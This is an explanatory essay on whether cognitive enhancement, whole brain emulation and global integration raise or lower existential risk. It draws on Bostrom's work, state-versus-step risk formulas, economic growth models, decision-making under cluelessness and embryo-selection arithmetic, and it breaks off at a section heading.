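# Cognitive enhancement, whole brain emulation and global integration: do they raise or lower existential risk?

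## Three candidate interventions and the question of their sign

Cognitive enhancement, whole brain emulation and global integration could each greatly change humanity's chances of surviving and doing well in the long run. Cognitive enhancement would make people smarter through drugs, training, devices, or genetic selection or editing. Whole brain emulation would run human minds as software. Global integration would tie the world's countries more closely together or put them under one authority. Each has advocates who expect it to make humanity safer, but it could also make a catastrophe more likely, and researchers disagree about which effect is larger.

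In his talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, compared trying to improve the far future to playing chess. A chess player cannot calculate every line to the end of the game, so she looks some moves ahead and judges the position by rough features, such as how many pieces each side has left, how freely they can move, and how safe the king is. Someone who wants humanity to avoid catastrophe cannot calculate to the end either, and needs rough features of the world to steer by. Bostrom simplified the disagreement by asking whether we want more or less of each candidate feature, and he called the answer its sign. The sign is positive if more of the feature lowers existential risk (roughly, the risk that humanity loses its future) and negative if more of it raises that risk.

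He went through twelve features. The answers below come from Bostrom's slides, the remarks from what he said aloud.

| Feature | Do we want more of it? | Bostrom's remark |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | No | Faster machines would probably bring AI sooner, and let people build it with less understanding |
| Whole brain emulation | No (?) | A guess about funding, "for complicated reasons" |
| Biological cognitive enhancement | Yes | We want faster progress |
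| Artificial intelligence | No | It should come a little later than it would by default |
| Lead of the front-running AI project | Yes | A long lead leaves time to slow down and add safety measures |
| Solutions to the problem of controlling advanced AI | Yes | We want faster progress |
| The effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with given resources | Yes | Good in many ways |
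| International peace and cooperation | Yes | "Looks good" |
| Synthetic biology | No (?) | It carries risks of its own but might help cognitive enhancement |
| Nanotechnology | No | We want slower progress |
| Economic growth | ? | People who have thought hard about it disagree |
| Preventing small and medium catastrophes | ? | Small disasters might provoke better safeguards |

Bostrom said yes to enhancement and international cooperation, and gave a doubtful no to extra funding for emulation. He called the list tentative and offered it as a set of areas to investigate. The three answers also rest on unequal amounts of work. He said only two words about cooperation. On enhancement he gave a best guess and referred the audience to his book. His research group had analysed emulation at length, and its members still held many different views. The other two questions may be easier, or they may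 not yet have had the same scrutiny.

### Existential risk and its four classes

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives the standard definition of an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of that life's potential for desirable development. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* compares the second outcome to a person spending a lifetime in prison or suffering severe brain damage.

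"Humanity" in this definition means Earth-originating intelligent life, and the biological species has no special standing. If people changed themselves until they no longer counted as *Homo sapiens*, or gave way to software minds, that alone would not be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom even allows that permanently banning any such change might be one. The definition therefore rules out the argument that enhancement and emulation are catastrophic simply because they would end the species as we know it.

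Bostrom sorts existential risks into four classes by how they relate to technological maturity, his term for a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity. One route, from Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002), is an engineered virus that spreads unnoticed for a long time and then kills most of the people it infects.
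- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives and never reaches maturity. A stable world regime might block technological change for good.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity in a form that is very bad and beyond repair. Machines without conscious experience might replace people, leaving a rich and capable civilisation with nobody in it to enjoy the wealth.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them, for instance to a hostile extraterrestrial civilisation.

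Bostrom sets the fourth class aside for practical purposes, because people alive now can affect what follows maturity only by making sure that humanity gets there in good order. The second and third classes must still be considered, because an intervention can prevent extinction and still bring about an existential catastrophe. All three interventions appear on published lists of existential risks. The Future of Humanity Institute lists the unwise use of human enhancement. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes an "upload" (an older word for an emulated mind) that repeatedly makes itself smarter, takes power, and keeps everyone else from uploading. It also describes a misguided world government that permanently halts progress, and a repressive one that reaches an advanced future but realizes only a small part of its potential value. The repressive government might well lower the chance of extinction,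 so it would look like a success if only extinctions were counted.

Part of the definition depends on values. Extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, but Bostrom acknowledges that nobody can classify a future as flawed without judging what is valuable. Two people might therefore agree on everything that emulation would cause but disagree about whether it raises or lowers existential risk, because one thinks a civilisation of software minds would be a good outcome and the other thinks it would be a disastrous one.

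The word "drastic" also matters, and *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) tests it with an invented case. Small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Forming one would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but it would permanently reduce the value of the future by 5% through lost diversity and tighter control. If a surviving future without the world government is worth 100 and extinction is worth nothing, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Forming the government has a positive sign, because it lowers existential risk and a 5% loss is hardly drastic, but it is the worse choice. At the same 5% loss, it would be the better choice only if it removed an extinction risk above 5%.

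The paper uses the case against Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, which says to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about this dispute, replied that the rule may be valuable as a heuristic even if it is false as a strict principle. That seems right, and Bostrom never claimed that the rule was valid without exception. But the case does show that knowing a change has a positive sign, meaning that it makes existential catastrophe less likely, doesn't settle whether the change is worth making.

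### What the three terms cover

Enhancement ranges from a drug that helps a tired person concentrate to genetic methods that might produce people cleverer than anyone now living. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one of a pair of essays by a researcher in the field (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), deals mainly with gains of 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius. It covers both raising the intelligence of living people and making future people more intelligent than they would otherwise be. It leaves out kindness, conscientiousness and emotional regulation, which are also important but which a method that raised IQ would not necessarily improve. Much of the disagreement over whether enhancement raises or lowers existential risk is about whether people who are smarter but no kinder would make the world safer.

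Whole brain emulation is a narrower term. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes it as scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original when run on suitable hardware. Engineers would be copying intelligence and would not necessarily have to understand it. Bostrom's doubtful "no" was about funding, which he distinguished from the question of whether emulation should ever exist. His 2013 paper lists emulations among the things a technologically mature civilisation could make. A person can consistently hope for emulations in the long run and think it a mistake to hurry them now.

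"Global integration" is the loosest of the terms. It runs together at least three things.

Coordination is the ability of states and other actors to make and keep agreements that serve them all. Dangers vary widely in how much coordination they require. Bostrom points out that any state with a space industry could, on its own, build an asteroid defence that protects everyone. Managing the climate may require the great majority of industrialized and industrializing countries to cooperate. Avoiding an arms race, or giving up a dangerous line of research, may require every state to take part, because one defector could undo the benefit.

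Interdependence is the linking of countries through trade, travel, finance and shared infrastructure. It can grow without anyone agreeing to it. Bostrom noted in a 2002 paper that modern travel, trade in food and city life make it easier for a new disease to quickly infect much of the world's population.

Political unification is the transfer of authority upwards, from many governments to fewer. Bostrom sees a long historical trend in this direction, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city states to nation states and regional alliances. The trend would end in what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that could prevent threats to its own supremacy.

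Coordination, economic interdependence and world government should not be assigned a single sign, because each can change without the others and they affect risk in different ways. Two hostile states that don't trade can still keep an arms treaty. A virus can spread along trade routes regardless of what the governments have signed. A world government could end arms races, but it would also remove the independent powers that might have corrected its errors. Showing that treaties reduce the risk of war would therefore not establish the effect of supply chains or a world state. Bostrom's "yes" in 2014 was for peace and cooperation, which is coordination, and should not be read as an endorsement of the other two.

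Even coordination may lower existential risk at some strengths and raise it at others. In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom warns that coordination strong enough to monitor the whole world population, or to censor dangerous information indefinitely, would create serious existential risks of its own unless it came with adequate safeguards. Coordination that strong approaches the powers of a world state.

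### Sign, size, cost and tractability

The sign of a change is only part of what a decision requires. It also matters how far the change would move the risk, what people would have to give up for it, and how much of it a given effort could bring about (its tractability). The Future of Humanity Institute judges that more funding for mapping large asteroids would probably reduce existential risk, but only by a tiny amount, since asteroids pose little danger over a century. World peace, by contrast, could have a very large effect, but nobody knows how to achieve much of it.

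Bostrom deliberately set these other questions aside to determine first whether an intervention's effect is positive or negative. Work on an intervention with a small positive effect is mostly wasted, but work on one with a negative effect does harm, and does more harm the better it succeeds. His example was an administrator in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everyone time. By ordinary standards this is a small improvement with no drawbacks, but if its main long-run effect is to help AI arrive a little sooner, and if sooner is worse, then the administrator has probably made the world slightly worse.

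He thought a feature is useful for steering only if people can tell whether a given action produces more of it and have strong reason to be sure of its sign. "Expected value" fails the first test because, although more of it is better by definition, the concept doesn't help people make any particular choice. The number of people in the lecture room is easy to count, but it fails the second test because nobody can say whether a larger number is good for the far future. "Global integration", treated as a single feature, does badly on both tests. A trade agreement, a disarmament treaty and a world parliament would all count as more of it, and there is no reason to expect them to all raise or all lower existential risk.

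### Technology, insight and coordination

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom also explains how something can be good in the end but harmful now. He imagines humanity's position as a point in a space whose three axes are technology, insight and coordination. The best region lies far out along all three. A civilisation there could do almost anything it chose, would understand what its choices meant, and could settle its conflicts without war. Technology and coordination give humanity more options, while insight helps people foresee where each option leads. He adds that humanity's values should not be corrupted on the way, a condition the axes leave out.

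Moving along an axis can reduce safety, because dangerous positions may lie between the present one and the good region, and the shortest path may run through them. Bostrom's main example is technology that advances faster than the other two. He compares discovery to drawing balls from an urn. Sooner or later someone may draw a black ball, an invention that is easy to make, enormously destructive and impossible to defend against. Nuclear weapons might have been one, but they need weapons-grade fissile material, which is rare and expensive to produce. If such an invention appears before the world has any means of restraining its use, civilisation does not last, because in a large enough population somebody will use it. Bostrom therefore proposes differential technological development, which means slowing the technologies that raise existential risk and speeding those that lower it, so that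 they arrive in a safer order.

Standing still would not solve the problem either. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. If the crew cut the engines back until the rocket only hovers, it stays up longer but falls when the fuel runs out. It is safer to keep enough thrust to escape the Earth's gravity, even though that burns the fuel faster.

The three interventions do not correspond one-to-one with the three axes, which is one reason their signs are hard to determine. Enhancement seems to increase insight, but it would also speed up technology because cleverer people would invent things faster. Emulation is primarily a technology, though it might add insight if wise people could run as software at high speed. Coordination has its own axis, but a world that became very well coordinated before it understood much about what is valuable could unanimously and permanently commit itself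 to a mistake. Bostrom makes a similar point by imagining a genie who will reliably grant humanity one wish for its future. Even if everybody agreed on the wish, they could choose a future that looked best at the time but was in fact dismal.

### The question in 2026

None of this is settled, but people are already acting on their guesses. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) makes the case for human intelligence amplification. Its author, who works on the subject and had taken its benefits for granted, wrote it after several people asked whether smarter people would simply build dangerous AI sooner. Part 2 collects the reasons to think they would. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, also suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses should help the world through the eventual transition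 to it. The paper itself works out when to launch such AI from the standpoint of people now alive. Bostrom had also planned to ask which timing would minimize existential risk, but in the forum version he put that off to future work "which might never get done". A group hosted by Carboncopies is updating the roadmap to emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). *Beyond Existential Risk* counts a permanent world government among the arrangements that could become fixed once AI reaches a general human level, which may happen within the lifetime of people now living.

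## How to work out whether an intervention raises or lowers risk

### State risk and step risk

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk builds up for as long as humanity stays in a given condition. For example, every year that countries keep nuclear weapons ready to launch adds another year's chance of nuclear war. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the creation of AI far more intelligent than people, and ends when the transition is over. Leaving a dangerous state sooner reduces the total state risk, but hurrying through a transition may leave its step risk unchanged or increase it. Bostrom compares this to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

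A simple formula combines the two:

S = exp(−hT) × Π(1 − pᵢ)

S is humanity's chance of survival, meaning its chance of avoiding every class of existential catastrophe. The yearly hazard, h, is the rate at which catastrophe strikes a world that has so far escaped it. T is the number of years of exposure, and each pᵢ is the risk of one step. Π means that the chances of getting through each step are multiplied together. The formula uses an exponential because a catastrophe can end the world only once, so the yearly risks do not simply add up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which a hazard of 1% a month adds up to 12% over a year, but the chance of catastrophe within that year is about 11%.

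Suppose, purely for illustration, that the hazard is 0.1% a year, that humanity must spend 100 years in its present condition, and that it faces one step with a risk of 10%. Then S is about 81.4%. An intervention that cut the exposure to 80 years would raise S to about 83.1%. But if the haste also raised the step risk above about 11.8%, S would fall below its original value. Conversely, a delay of 20 years would raise S if people used the time to bring the step risk below about 8.2%.

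These results depend heavily on h. If the hazard were 1% a year, saving the same twenty years would be worthwhile unless it pushed the step risk above about 26%. Two people who agree about the dangers of the transition may therefore disagree about whether to hurry because they disagree about how dangerous the present is.

Bostrom thought the state risks of the world before advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of AI itself. Kenzi Amodei disagreed in *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on his book. She appealed to the Great Filter, whatever explains why we see no alien civilisations. If that obstacle still lies ahead of us, the background danger may be larger than it looks. An online encyclopedia entry, *state vs step risk*, agrees with Bostrom. It associates state risks with nature and step risks with human activity, and infers that most of the danger lies in transitions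 because human activity poses far more existential risk than nature. That inference is weak, because the risk of nuclear war comes from human activity yet accumulates year by year.

One technology can carry both kinds of risk. In Gan's model of a frontier AI company, systems already in use create a state hazard, and each advance to a stronger system creates a step hazard. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged. During a pause there is no step hazard, but the existing systems remain dangerous. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of competing AI firms, also assumes that capabilities already ahead of safety remain dangerous.

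Delay helps in Gan's model only because safety research can use the time to make every later system less dangerous. In his numerical scenario, development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A company that first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the usual development path some months late, lowers the risk to 8%. That figure assumes the lowest research productivity at which the plan still works. Gan based the inputs on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't measure the danger.

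### The order in which technologies arrive

The formula multiplies the step risks together as if they were independent, so it gives the same answer whichever step comes first. Differential technological development assumes that the risks are not independent. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks. The argument starts from Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless civilisation collapses, people will eventually develop every generally useful technology that is possible. If that is right, refusing a technology only postpones it, and the choice is which technology to develop first.

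Bostrom gives the example of superintelligent AI and advanced nanotechnology, the ability to build machines and materials molecule by molecule. He thinks superintelligence could remove the danger from nanotechnology, but that nanotechnology would not make superintelligence safe. To use invented figures again, developing superintelligence might carry a 10% risk and developing nanotechnology a 5% risk. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces both risks and has an 85.5% chance of survival. If superintelligence comes first and then makes nanotechnology safe, the chance is 90%. It can therefore be safer to develop the more dangerous technology first. Researchers have made similar arguments about whether emulation should precede other forms of AI.

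Much of this depends on the conjecture that these technologies will eventually be developed. If a ban could hold permanently, humanity could decide whether to develop a technology at all, and not just in what order to develop them. But a permanent ban has drawbacks, since the state risks of a world without the technology would continue, and a broad enough ban would amount to permanent stagnation. Even if the conjecture is true, a technology might not arrive for a long time. One delayed by three centuries would arrive in a world with different institutions and defences, and nobody can say now how dangerous it would be there.

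Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for governments and research funders in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They recommend advancing three sorts of technology: safety technologies, which make a dangerous technology itself less harmful; defensive technologies, which protect people from its effects; and substitutes, which provide the same benefit with less risk. Their example of a substitute is low-emission energy, which they also use to support their claim that the approach can still help after a harmful technology has spread widely. Applying the principle requires foreseeing what a technology will do and being able to change when it arrives, and the researchers conclude that both are sometimes possible. Foresight looks like the harder requirement for enhancement and emulation, because each could be protective or dangerous depending on how people use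 it.

### Arguments that keep reversing

Each new consideration can change the answer, even with a clear account of state risk, step risk and order. Bostrom calls a series of such considerations a deliberation ladder. In his 2014 talk he gave an example about whether to fund nanotechnology, based partly on arguments from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*.

1. Fund it. It could bring better medicine, better manufacturing and clean energy.
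2. Don't fund it. Armies and terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction.
3. Fund it. Somebody will develop it anyway, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will get there first.
4. Don't fund it. Responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare.
5. Fund it at once. Nobody will prepare seriously until a large project is under way. A project that starts earlier also starts from less knowledge and takes longer to finish, so starting now leaves the most time for preparation.
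6. Oppose funding. Superintelligence or worldwide surveillance might arrive first and remove much of the danger, and humanity will have to face the risks of those technologies in any case.
7. Don't oppose funding. A small group could hardly change a national budget, and a campaign would antagonise scientists whose help it needs. It would do better to befriend the researchers and press for safeguards.

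Bostrom saw no reason to think that the ladder ends there. But the reversals are less confusing than they look in a list. The final argument is about whether a small group should campaign against nanotechnology, and it is compatible with the view that nanotechnology should come later. Other rungs depend on facts that somebody could investigate, such as whether serious preparation for a technology starts only once there is a large project, or how far ahead the responsible developers are.

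Bostrom offers several reasons why such ladders arise when people try to do good on the largest scale. One is lack of practice. Billions of people have tried to live a good ordinary life and learned from the results, but nobody has had comparable feedback on steering a civilisation over millions of years.

### Economic growth and cumulative risk

In 2014, Bostrom put a question mark next to several features, including economic growth. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses an economic model to study how growth affects survival. The result also matters for enhancement and emulation, since both might speed up technology in general.

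The first case includes only state risk. The hazard depends only on the level of technology, which keeps rising without limit. Cumulative risk, X, is the hazard added up over all future time, and the chance of survival is exp(−X), which is the earlier formula without the steps. Because technology passes through each level once, X is also the sum, over all levels, of the hazard at each level multiplied by the time humanity spends there. Faster growth shortens the time at every level, so it lowers cumulative risk even if the hazard rises for a while.

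This works only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero quickly enough for X to be finite. Otherwise catastrophe is certain in the end, with or without a temporary burst of growth. A permanent halt also makes catastrophe certain in the model, because any constant hazard, however small, adds up without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine setting the world back to 1924. The yearly danger might be much lower at first, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and with enough repetitions one would go wrong.

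The fuller model adds a reason why the hazard might fall, which is wealth. New technology raises the hazard, but a planner can lower it by giving up consumption. The hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that society enjoys. Under the assumption that β > α > 0, a society that held its consumption fixed and spent every further gain on safety could bring the hazard down.

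In this model, a poor society consumes everything it can and lets the danger grow. A richer society gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose, so at some point it starts spending on safety, and it spends more over time. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, in a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. This happens even if the planner cares little about the distant future. Faster growth then reduces risk by shortening the dangerous period and by making the future more valuable, which justifies stricter precautions even before the growth arrives.

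Survival still depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, measured in the model by γ. If γ is above 1, consumption can improve life only up to a limit, and spending on safety eventually grows fast enough to give humanity a chance of lasting indefinitely. If γ is 1 or below, catastrophe is certain in the long run even under the best policy. In his original solo draft, Aschenbrenner also warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if larger economies are much more dangerous and research yields sharply diminishing returns.

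Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with γ at 1.5, economic growth of 2% a year and a current hazard of 0.1% a year. In this example, the hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving from today onward is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the survival formula, one additional step risk of about 1.1% from the leap would cancel this modest gain.

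They also examine step risk, which they call transition risk. It depends on how fast technology is advancing. If doubling the speed exactly doubles the yearly hazard, each discovery carries the same danger whenever it comes, and speed does not change the total risk. If doubling the speed more than doubles the hazard, faster progress raises cumulative risk unless policy responds. An optimal policy response makes speed much less dangerous in the model, but only once society has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, which has not yet happened in the illustration. This benefit also depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, rather than protective equipment in a single laboratory.

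In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate which minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. That rate could still be above or below the current one, so 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary, goes too far in concluding that slowing technological progress usually makes civilisation less safe. The newsletter itself quotes a passage saying that the safest growth rate can be finite when faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concluded more cautiously from earlier models of the same family that safety deserves more weight than faster growth, other things being equal.

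According to a forum summary of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the model because it made consumption the source of danger, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The 2024 version largely answers this objection by having technology raise the hazard directly. A participant in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* doubted that rushing through a period of high risk could be wise if the peak were high enough. With pure state risk, rushing could still be wise, because a high peak is a reason to spend less time near it. The doubt is justified if going faster makes the peak higher.

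The planner is the weakest part of the model. A commenter called Carl argued in a 2019 discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that countries spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered or left behind, and will keep doing so however rich they become. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly notes that a failure of coordination could prevent the Kuznets curve. It adds that advanced AI might have its values fixed before anyone recognised the danger from growth, in which case the safeguards might never come.

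Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety does not respond to technology. Protective policies and tools improve over time, at a pace that growth cannot change. If technology advances slowly enough, these improvements outpace the danger and cumulative risk is finite. If it advances too quickly, cumulative risk becomes infinite and survival is impossible. They present this as a case of policy failing to respond as it should, and say that only a severe and lasting failure would make slower progress safer.

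Such a failure seems plausible, because treaties take years to negotiate and rivals have reasons not to wait for them. The model does show that slowing everything down adds state risk, which advocates of caution sometimes ignore. It gives much less support to speeding up one technology, because its main result assumes that all technologies, protective and dangerous, speed up together. Enhancement and emulation would each be unlikely to speed up all technologies together.

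### Acting when the sign is unknown

Sometimes analysis can't settle whether an intervention raises or lowers risk. *Cluelessness* (2016), by the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, distinguishes two forms of this problem. Helping someone across the road slightly alters the timing of other people's lives, and so which children they later conceive, with enormous and unpredictable effects. But there is no reason to expect those effects to be good rather than bad, so it seems reasonable to treat the possibilities as cancelling out. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, we have specific reasons to expect large good effects and large bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, saving lives with malaria nets may change the size of future populations, and there are serious arguments both that this would help and that it would harm. All three interventions seem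 to be cases of complex cluelessness, since there are specific arguments in both directions and we can't assume that they cancel out.

In the survival example, suppose that cutting the exposure from 100 to 80 years would raise the step risk from 10% to somewhere between 10.5% and 13%, and that the evidence can't narrow the range. The change would improve the chance of survival by about 1.2 percentage points at the low end of that range and reduce it by about 1.1 points at the high end.

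One reply to Greaves is that a rational person must still have a best guess, and should act on it. Someone who took the middle of the range, 11.75%, would expect the change to improve survival by 0.03 percentage points and would go ahead. But the evidence gives no reason to choose the middle, and a slightly different guess would reverse the decision. Defenders of imprecise probabilities therefore represent such a belief by the whole range. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen considered a rule on which an option is permissible unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range. In the example, the rule permits both acting and leaving things alone. Mogensen pointed out that if long-run effects matter as much as they seem to, the rule may not even allow us to say that giving to a highly effective charity is better than giving to an ordinary one.

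Using a range of probabilities still requires us to list the possible outcomes. Anthony DiGiovanni argued in *The Challenge of Unawareness for Impartial Altruist Action Guidance* (2025) that many consequences of our actions have never occurred to us, and that we understand others only in the vaguest terms, so even comparing ranges may not give us an answer. One response, from Sylvester Kollin and colleagues in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), is to set aside the effects we are clueless about and decide based on the rest. This is useful for decisions about malaria nets, whose immediate benefit is clear, but less useful for a question that concerns only existential risk, because the effects we would set aside are the ones in dispute.

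Another approach is to choose the policy that does best in the worst case. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, do this for a regulator who doesn't know what a company is learning about a technology or how far the company's interests depart from society's. They find that a cap on how fast the technology may expand, revised as evidence comes in, gives the best guarantee. Gan finds that a regulator who doesn't know how productive safety research will be can promise to keep both danger and delay within fixed limits only if the regulator can rule out very low productivity. In his scenario, the minimum productivity is 57% of his central value. Worst-case reasoning therefore still requires some knowledge of how bad the worst case can be, which DiGiovanni doubts we have. It is also hard to apply when doing nothing also has a terrible worst case.

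When the options are closely balanced, finding out which is better can easily matter more than choosing between them now. Suppose in the example that step risks of 10.5% and 13% are equally likely, and that a study could reveal which is true. Acting without the study gains 0.03 percentage points on average, while acting only if the study finds the lower risk gains about 0.6 points. Each year of waiting loses about 0.08 points at a hazard of 0.1% a year, so the study would justify several years' delay. Real studies are less conclusive, and at a hazard of 1% a year, waiting would soon cancel the gain.

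Bostrom, who said he had no crisp answer, recommended more analysis too. He also advised shrinking the change in expected value that a new argument seems to imply. When researchers keep finding considerations that overturn earlier ones, they will probably find another. If there were a 30% chance that a further argument would reverse the conclusion with equal strength, the expected change would be only 40% of what it first appeared to be. The size of the reduction should also depend on the quality of the argument. It should be much smaller for a tested finding about how vaccines work than for a long chain of speculation about the politics of software minds.

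The analysis itself may also contain a mistake, as Bostrom stressed in 2013. When the calculated risk is very small, most of the actual risk may come from this possibility. Suppose a study puts the chance of some disaster at one in a million, but there is one chance in a thousand that the study is badly flawed, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is. The possible flaw then contributes a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the figure in the study.

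His other main advice was to avoid acting hastily, particularly in ways that nobody can undo. Koh and Sanguanmoo give a reason, using a model in which a company can expand a technology but never withdraw it. In that model, holding back now preserves the option of stopping later if bad news arrives. But restraint is safe only to the extent that it is also reversible. A ten-year moratorium leaves the next generation free to decide differently, though it means ten years of state risk, whereas a permanent ban would itself be irreversible.

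## What cognitive enhancement can do, and how soon

Whether smarter people would make the world safer depends partly on how much smarter they could become, and how soon. Test designers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15 points, which puts about two-thirds of people between 85 and 115. Every method that works today raises a person's IQ only modestly. The methods that might raise it much further depend on techniques that nobody has yet made to work safely in humans.

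### Schooling, nutrition and drugs

Education is the form of cognitive enhancement with the best evidence. In a 2018 meta-analysis covering more than 600,000 people, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that each extra year of schooling adds 1 to 5 IQ points. It is less clear how much of this gain is in general reasoning and how much comes from practice at the particular skills that IQ tests measure.

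Nutrition helps mainly by removing deficiencies. A growing brain needs iodine, and children in iodine-poor regions score several points lower on average than children who get enough. Better food and more schooling are among the usual explanations for the Flynn effect, the long rise in test scores over the twentieth century. *SRG 4*, another set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, puts the rise at about 3 points a decade and adds that it may be ending. Thirty years at that rate would add 9 points, while choosing the best of ten embryos over an average one would add about 7, according to the boldest commercial claim discussed below. But rich countries already have most of the gains from nutrition and schooling, and the largest remaining gains are in places where children still lack basic nutrients and schools.

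Stimulants such as methylphenidate and modafinil act on the brain's signalling chemicals, chiefly dopamine and noradrenaline, and make people more alert. Trials in healthy adults have found small average improvements in cognitive performance, around a fifth of a standard deviation for methylphenidate and less for modafinil, and no improvement on many tests. The effect wears off within a day. These drugs may help a tired scientist finish an experiment, but there is little evidence that they let anyone solve problems they couldn't solve before.

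### The arithmetic of embryo selection

Embryo selection adds a genetic test to in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A clinic fertilises several eggs from one couple, takes a few cells from each embryo, and reads their DNA. Software then gives each embryo a polygenic score, which is a sum of a very large number of genetic variants, weighted by how strongly each correlated with higher cognitive test results in studies of adults. The clinic implants the embryo with the highest score. The method doesn't alter DNA, so it can only select among embryos the couple could have conceived anyway.

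A short formula gives the expected gain:

gain = E(n) × s × r

- E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations above the average. It is 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.
- s is the spread among siblings, the standard deviation of their IQs around their own family's average. Brothers and sisters resemble each other, so it is smaller than the 15 points for the whole population. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, s is 15 × √0.5, or about 10.6 points.
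- r is the accuracy of the score within families, the correlation between siblings' scores and their actual IQs. Its square is the share of the variation among siblings that the score predicts.

With ten embryos and an r of 0.3, the expected gain is 1.54 × 10.6 × 0.3, or about 4.9 points. Doubling the number of embryos from five to ten raises the gain by only a third, while doubling r doubles it. The gain is measured from the couple's average embryo. *Sibling variation in polygenic traits and DNA recombination mapping* shows that embryos' scores in IVF families cluster around the midpoint of their parents' scores, so a couple with low scores could choose their best embryo and still have a child below the population average.

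Later work on existential risk usually starts from Shulman and Bostrom's calculation in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which replaces s × r in the formula.

| Selection | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
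| Best of 10, repeated for 5 generations | under 65 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 10 generations | under 130 |

Selecting from a hundred times as many embryos only doubles the gain, but repeating the selection keeps adding to it, though by less each time. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection on its own might have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following fifty years.

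Five years later, *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) gave a much smaller estimate. The researchers took the genomes of 919 young Greek men who had sat cognitive tests, paired them at random as if they were couples, and simulated how their chromosomes would mix to produce virtual children. Picking the child with the best score from each family gave an average gain of about 3 IQ points with ten embryos, and about 2.5 with five, the typical yield of an IVF cycle.

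The two papers largely agree on the mathematics but assume different scores. Shulman and Bostrom considered a mature score with a predicted spread of 7.5 points. That implies an r of about 0.71, so the score would capture half the variation among siblings, roughly the most that common genetic variants could explain. Karavani and colleagues used a score available in 2018 that explained 4.3% of the variation, an r of about 0.21. With that r, the formula gives 3.4 points for ten embryos and 2.6 for five, close to what the simulation produced.

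Karavani and colleagues also showed how uncertain the result is for any one child. Suppose that a better score explains 15% of the variation in IQ, that two average parents choose from ten embryos, and that the score and the parents' own IQs together account for all genetic influence. The child's expected IQ is then 106, but the 95% range is 88 to 125, and the chance of an IQ below 100 is about one in four. The researchers also tested selection for height, using data from 28 large families with grown children. The child with the best score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families, according to *Questions and answers on our paper*, published by the researchers' own group, the Carmi Lab.

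### Accuracy within families, and what companies sell

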